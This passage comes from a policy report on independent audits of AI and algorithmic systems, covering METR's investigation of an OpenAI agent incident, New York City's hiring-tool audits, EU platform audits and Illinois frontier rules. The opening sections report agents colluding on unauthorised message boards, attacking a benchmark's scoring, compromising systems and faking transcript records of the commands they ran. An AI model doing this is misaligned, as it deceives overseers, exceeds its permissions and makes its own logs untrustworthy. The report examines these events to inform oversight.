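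With this material, the team established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed more at finding out how the benchmark was scored than at stealing the answers. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record to show a different command from the one they had run. Nobody could have found this out by testing OpenAI's public products.

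#### What the team could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation's questions and its period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem.

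OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but METR did not see the document before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Readers therefore have an outside account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI for whether its safeguards would have caught them.

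The team also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The precaution was understandable, but it prevented METR from changing the model's instructions to see whether it still attacked. Before METR wrote this report at OpenAI's invitation, it had called for inquiries into how such "motives" arise from training and deployment, as The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigation did not cover the causes. The Center for Democracy and Technology worries about assessments that miss the main sources of risk, and a client that sets the questions can cause this even if it withholds no documents.

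The transcripts were also so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that METR had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself played a small part in the attack. In one case, an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively, though METR found no evidence that the failure was deliberate. Using models from several developers and having people check a random sample would reduce the risk, but both take time.

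#### Access as a form of payment

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone, some of which METR made. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and it said that the company had not.

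This was an improvement on at least one earlier arrangement. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

The more difficult problem is that METR wants developers to invite it again. The team writes in its report that it knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from allowing such investigations, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. So although METR takes no fee, it can still have something to lose from a critical report, because it depends on developers for access much as the Gujarat auditors depended on plants for income.

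One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, while another thought it much better than having only the company's account. The second view seems closer to the truth for the questions METR was allowed to answer, since METR published embarrassing details and described its own limits. But a company can't use those answers as evidence about the many questions it left out. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the investigation examined one area in depth but was narrow in the others. They want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when something new comes up. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

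A legal right of access would help assessors more than further goodwill from developers. If a developer had to admit an investigator after a serious incident, as an airline must after a crash, the investigator could publish a harsh report without losing the chance to examine the next incident.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also depends on employees of the company it assesses who know where the records are and what they mean. About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

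The two sides disagree about the reasons. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company cited a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no details. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

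Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their joint letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also denied leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's latest model.

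Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss somebody who passes on information without permission, even to an auditor, and OpenAI may be unable to discuss the details for legal reasons. But whichever side is right, anyone who becomes the contact for the next auditor will know what happened to Korbak and may answer fewer questions. The letter said the three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

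Before an audit starts, the company and the auditor could agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases. The auditor could also have the right to interview employees without a manager present, and to report to the board if the company removes the auditor's main contact during the audit or soon afterwards. The company could still punish real leaks, but these rules would make it harder to confuse leaks with cooperation with the auditor.

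### Showing that an assessor is competent

Independence and access are of little use to an assessor who doesn't know what to look for. Few firms have all the knowledge a frontier audit requires, including AI testing, computer security and company governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms subcontract or form consortia. Even assessing the claims agent requires people who understand statistics, language models and home insurance.

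The UK government considered three ways to help buyers recognise competent assessors: certifying or registering individuals, certifying processes, or having UKAS accredit firms.

DSIT decided to start with people rather than processes or firms. Certifying a process requires knowing what a good one looks like, and UKAS needs a standard to accredit a firm against. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so both options would have been difficult to apply to much of the market. People can learn the basic skills now and update them as the methods change. A professional register would also help small specialists, which may have excellent staff but no well-known brand.

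A personal certificate does not guarantee a good audit, though. An insurer that hires a firm with two certified auditors may find that neither did much of the work, or that the firm gave them a week for a job that needed a month. The Gujarat auditors had the required degrees and certificates, yet false readings were common. Certifying people might therefore do more good if auditors whose work failed a recheck were also removed from the register.

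A practical test would show whether assessors can find faults, whereas exams and CVs show what they know. An examiner could plant ten serious faults in a copy of the claims agent, such as a payment limit that fails when the customer uploads two receipts, and require candidates to find at least eight. An assessor with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 60% chance would pass about 17% of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the weaker assessor's chance of passing would fall to about 5%, while the stronger one's would rise slightly to 96%. These figures assume that finding one fault doesn't help with finding the others. The examiner would need to change the faults regularly so that candidates couldn't learn them from each other.

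Assessors also need supervision after they qualify. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The clearinghouse would have a similar role but could also assign the work.

### Legal protection and liability

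Assessors need legal protection while they test. A researcher who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model, or to break into an agent's tools, may violate the developer's terms of use and possibly laws against hacking. An assessor working under contract can get permission in advance, but an outsider who suspects that a company's claims are false usually can't. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for researchers and auditors who act in good faith. An auditor would have to follow established best practice to qualify, so one who carelessly exposed customers' files would not be protected.

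The two federal plans would protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes, but the case for protecting an assessor from being sued over a careless report is much weaker when the possible loss is a few hundred thousand pounds.

Suppose an assessor would have to spend £20,000 on having claims handlers settle the test disputes, and skipping this work adds a 5% chance of missing a fault that would cost policyholders £1 million. The expected harm from skipping it is £50,000, so the work is worth doing, and an assessor liable for the whole loss would do it. But if the contract limits the assessor's liability to its £60,000 fee, skipping the work saves it £20,000 and raises its expected liability by £3,000.

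Liability alone would give the assessor a reason to do the work only if the limit were above £400,000 (0.05 × £400,000 = £20,000). A small firm could buy insurance for that amount, and its insurer might then ask how it tests. But if the insurance covered everything at a fixed price, liability would again give the assessor no reason to do the work. The policyholders also have no contract with the assessor, so they might not be able to recover their losses from it.

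Gujarat's bonus for accurate readings gave auditors a financial reason to get them right, without any lawsuits. A body that assigned assessors to claims agents could likewise hold back part of the fee until a second panel had rechecked some of the disputes. The assessor would learn the result within weeks, while a court case might take years and would start only if a policyholder noticed the mistake.

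## What happened where independent audits were already required

Gujarat's factories were required to hire auditors, and two newer laws require the same of some companies that use algorithms. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws let the company choose and pay its auditor. Researchers have had time to check the resulting reports, so the laws offer some evidence of what compulsory audits achieve.

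### How New York City measures bias

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools such as software that ranks CVs. An employer that uses one for hiring or promotion in the city must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the agency in charge.

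The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may discriminate, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

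The ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good candidates, and a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that some auditors had used randomly generated scores instead of the tool's record with real applicants. About 16% of the audit reports in its sample used test data of some kind. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer's published figures may include few or none of its own applicants.

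Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced only 30 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.5. If it advanced them all, the ratio is 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues found that, under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

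The city left much of the audit method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the auditor has to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access can be difficult because the law places its duties on the employer, while the model and its training data usually belong to a software vendor.

### How employers could decide the law did not reach them

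For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In late 2023 they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because some presumably didn't use such tools and others could decide that theirs were not covered. The law applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

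Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a written test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives each of the three a third and needs none. Applicants can't see these weights, and the city can see them only if it investigates. The home insurer could avoid a similarly worded law on claims agents by saying the agent's recommendation counts no more than a claims handler's opinion.

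Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Some employers also have a reason to hide an audit they have already paid for. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer with a ratio of 0.6 believes that publishing it adds a 10% chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case, publishing has an expected cost of $1 million. That is more than a full year of maximum fines, which the employer was far from certain to face. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered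 tools and then declined to publish them.

This may explain why nearly all the impact ratios in the first reports were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found a larger set of 116 audits, in 44 reports published up to early November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The findings are compatible because one audit contains many ratios, but the later one shows that some employers did publish unflattering results.

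The law created some work for assessors, but not much. Eleven known auditors produced the 44 reports, an average of four each over 16 months. Three firms, including Shea Brown's BABL AI, produced more than half.

### An enforcer that mostly waited for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

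The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results. The department might have rejected some of these after a proper investigation. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the review provides very little evidence about employers that had published nothing, where serious violations were probably more common.

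The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their summary of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

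The department has since become more active generally. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

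These changes make fines under Local Law 144 more likely, but much of the department's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions. More staff would not stop an employer from lawfully giving a tool less weight in hiring decisions to escape the audit. The city council has ordered a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*), which might give the council a reason to revisit the definition.

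### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of scope, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that need an audit. Each must have an independent auditor check its compliance with the Act at least once a year, and must publish the report. The duties range from narrow ones, such as confirming receipt of a complaint about illegal content, to the very broad one of assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to things like elections and public health.

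Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them. Every service except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion. In the second round, a year later, 19 of the 21 services that published reports received one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The auditors' conclusions on individual duties were much more favourable. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) gives these shares:

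| Auditor's conclusion on a duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A platform can do well on most duties and still get a negative opinion overall. If an auditor checks 50 duties and the platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each, it has a 95% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to tell a careless platform from a fairly careful one.

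The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may reflect real improvement, since platforms had a year to correct their procedures. But the three shares add up to 100% in each round, so KPMG seems to have left out the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. If an auditor fails a platform on a duty one year and gives no conclusion the next, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing. At least one platform had results that went from negative to no conclusion.

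#### Withheld opinions and X's change of auditor

The Commission was already investigating several platforms during the first audits. An audit industry group advised its members that they should often give no conclusion on a duty under investigation, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor had not seen. EY accordingly gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis for this in the Act. His argument seems strong, because an independent opinion would be most useful on these duties, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully.

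The consultancy FTI, which audited X (formerly Twitter), gave conclusions despite the Commission's investigation and was the only auditor in the first round to fail a platform on systemic risk. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected these risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on its systemic risk duties, citing the investigation. X then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

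X may have had other reasons to change auditors, and it was already under more suspicion than most platforms. But the case shows that a company can legally replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one. Random assignment in Gujarat removed the pressure this puts on auditors. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It based the fine on its own findings, so an active regulator can still penalize a platform whose auditor is lenient.

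#### Auditing a company against its own definitions

Holznagel's other criticisms concern the audits that did take place. An auditor who checks whether Facebook acts "promptly" has to decide what "promptly" means. EY instead copied the text of the law and used Facebook's own definitions, after agreeing in its contract not to give legal interpretations. Auditors also seem to have done little direct testing of the platforms, such as sending a large number of complaints and measuring the response. On systemic risk, they mostly checked whether the platform had a documented procedure, without judging whether the platform had identified the right risks.

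EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases, though these seem to be reasons to examine an algorithm.

The reports still contain information that was not public before. For instance, they show that Facebook starts to restrict a user who "frequently" breaks the rules only after seven violations in a year. Regulators and campaigners can now argue about whether that threshold is too high.

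Progress is less evident on the broadest duties. Liberties, a civil rights group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the two rounds and found no meaningful change in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. Platforms have little reason to write better risk reports if auditors check only that the reports exist.

### When the duty arrives before the assessors

The accounting firms' narrow approach at least let them finish most of the audits on time. The EU's rules on medical devices ran into a different problem, a shortage of approved assessors, known as notified bodies. The stricter rules the EU adopted in 2017 generally require a notified body to certify devices above the lowest risk class, and they required existing notified bodies to apply for approval again.

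In January 2023 the European Commission reported that 36 bodies had this approval. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, when the transition period was due to end, which was too few to cover even the applications they already had. Many devices already in use could no longer have been sold legally. The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

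The extension was probably better for patients than a sudden shortage of devices. But it meant hospitals would keep buying products approved under rules the EU had already judged too weak, and manufacturers that had paid early for the new certificate lost part of their advantage. A legislature that sets a deadline before the assessors exist may have to move it. The later start in the July federal bill on frontier models is meant to prevent this.

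### Who could do the Illinois audits in 2028

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), trade groups such as NetChoice used a similar argument against the Illinois law, saying that there were no certified auditors for frontier models. New York State's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it during later negotiations.

Nobody has published an official count of the developers that will need an audit. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI probably exceed the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Microsoft, Amazon and some Chinese companies might too, so about ten is a reasonable guess. The number should become clearer from January 2027. Large frontier developers will then have to file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and the state will publish a list of those that have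 filed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Auditors are harder to count because no organisation accredits firms for this work. The large accounting firms would have to hire or borrow people who understand the models, and groups with that expertise, such as METR, are not audit firms.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of people required need not be an obstacle in itself. Suppose each audit takes eight people three months, and two of the eight are specialists in frontier model safety. Ten audits would take 20 person-years, five of them from specialists. Doing all ten in the same quarter would take 80 people, including 20 specialists. Accounting firms could easily supply the other 60. Finding the specialists would be harder, because many people with the right knowledge work for the developers, and some of the others may still hold shares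 in a developer from an earlier job.

A long queue like the one for medical devices therefore seems unlikely in Illinois. The platform audits are probably a better guide. A few accounting firms may win most of the contracts, finish on time and concentrate on what they already know how to check. A developer unhappy with its auditor would have few alternatives, but it could switch if even one of them were lenient.

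### Which conditions went with closer scrutiny

The table sets the two older laws beside the Illinois law.

| | New York City hiring tools | EU online platforms | Illinois frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | Mostly the employer | The European Commission | Thresholds for computing power and revenue |
| What the auditor checks against | A fixed calculation with no pass mark | Broad duties, often as the platform defines them | Mainly the developer's own framework |
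| What the public can read | A summary on the employer's website | A report with redactions | A summary and a redacted report |
| Who enforces the law | A city department that mostly waited for complaints | The Commission, which also investigates on its own | The attorney general, with no record yet |
| Who does the audits | At least 11 firms, most with few reports | Mostly three accounting firms | Not yet known |

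These laws differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, companies seem to publish audits far more often when the law is clear about whom it covers. In the second round, 21 of 23 designated platforms and search engines had published an audit by early December 2025, while the students in New York found one for about 5% of employers with jobs in the city. Illinois should do well on this point, since the leading developers would struggle to argue that they are too small to be covered.

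Comparisons within a single law are more informative about the other features. In New York, the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller found 17 potential ones among the same companies, which suggests that the enforcer's effort matters a great deal. A precise rule makes an audit easier, but the auditor still has to ask for the evidence. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors mostly agreed on narrow duties such as keeping records, but FTI gave no conclusion on X's record-keeping because it could not verify that the company had kept the documents.

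Outsiders could find most of the faults described above because the reports were published. But requiring publication can also backfire. In New York, an employer with a bad result could avoid trouble by not posting it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them together. This would make it harder to withdraw or replace an embarrassing report, but it would not catch an employer that never disclosed that it used a tool.

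Illinois's law is weakest on the audit standard, because each developer writes the framework it is audited against, much as Facebook defined "promptly" for itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites this wording from existing frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer that never consults an outside expert would still comply, so an auditor could not report a breach. The state could reduce the problem by publishing guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, as the center suggests, but only a minimum standard for the frameworks would remove it.

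The platform audits resemble frontier audits most closely. In both, a small number of rich companies choose their own auditors, the most important risks are new and hard to measure, and much of the evidence is confidential. Frontier audits are harder in one way, because researchers can study a social network's effects on millions of users while it operates, but catastrophes are too rare to study this way.

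New York's law and the medical-device rules are better guides for ordinary products like the claims agent, where there are many more companies, the harms are easier to count, and a shortage of assessors is a real danger. If a law required an outside test of 2,000 such products a year, at 100 hours each (the upper end for many of the tests in Singapore's pilot), the work would need about 120 full-time testers. That many people could be trained within a few years, but probably not in time for a single early deadline. A legislature could start with products that make decisions without a person's approval and add the others as more assessors qualify.
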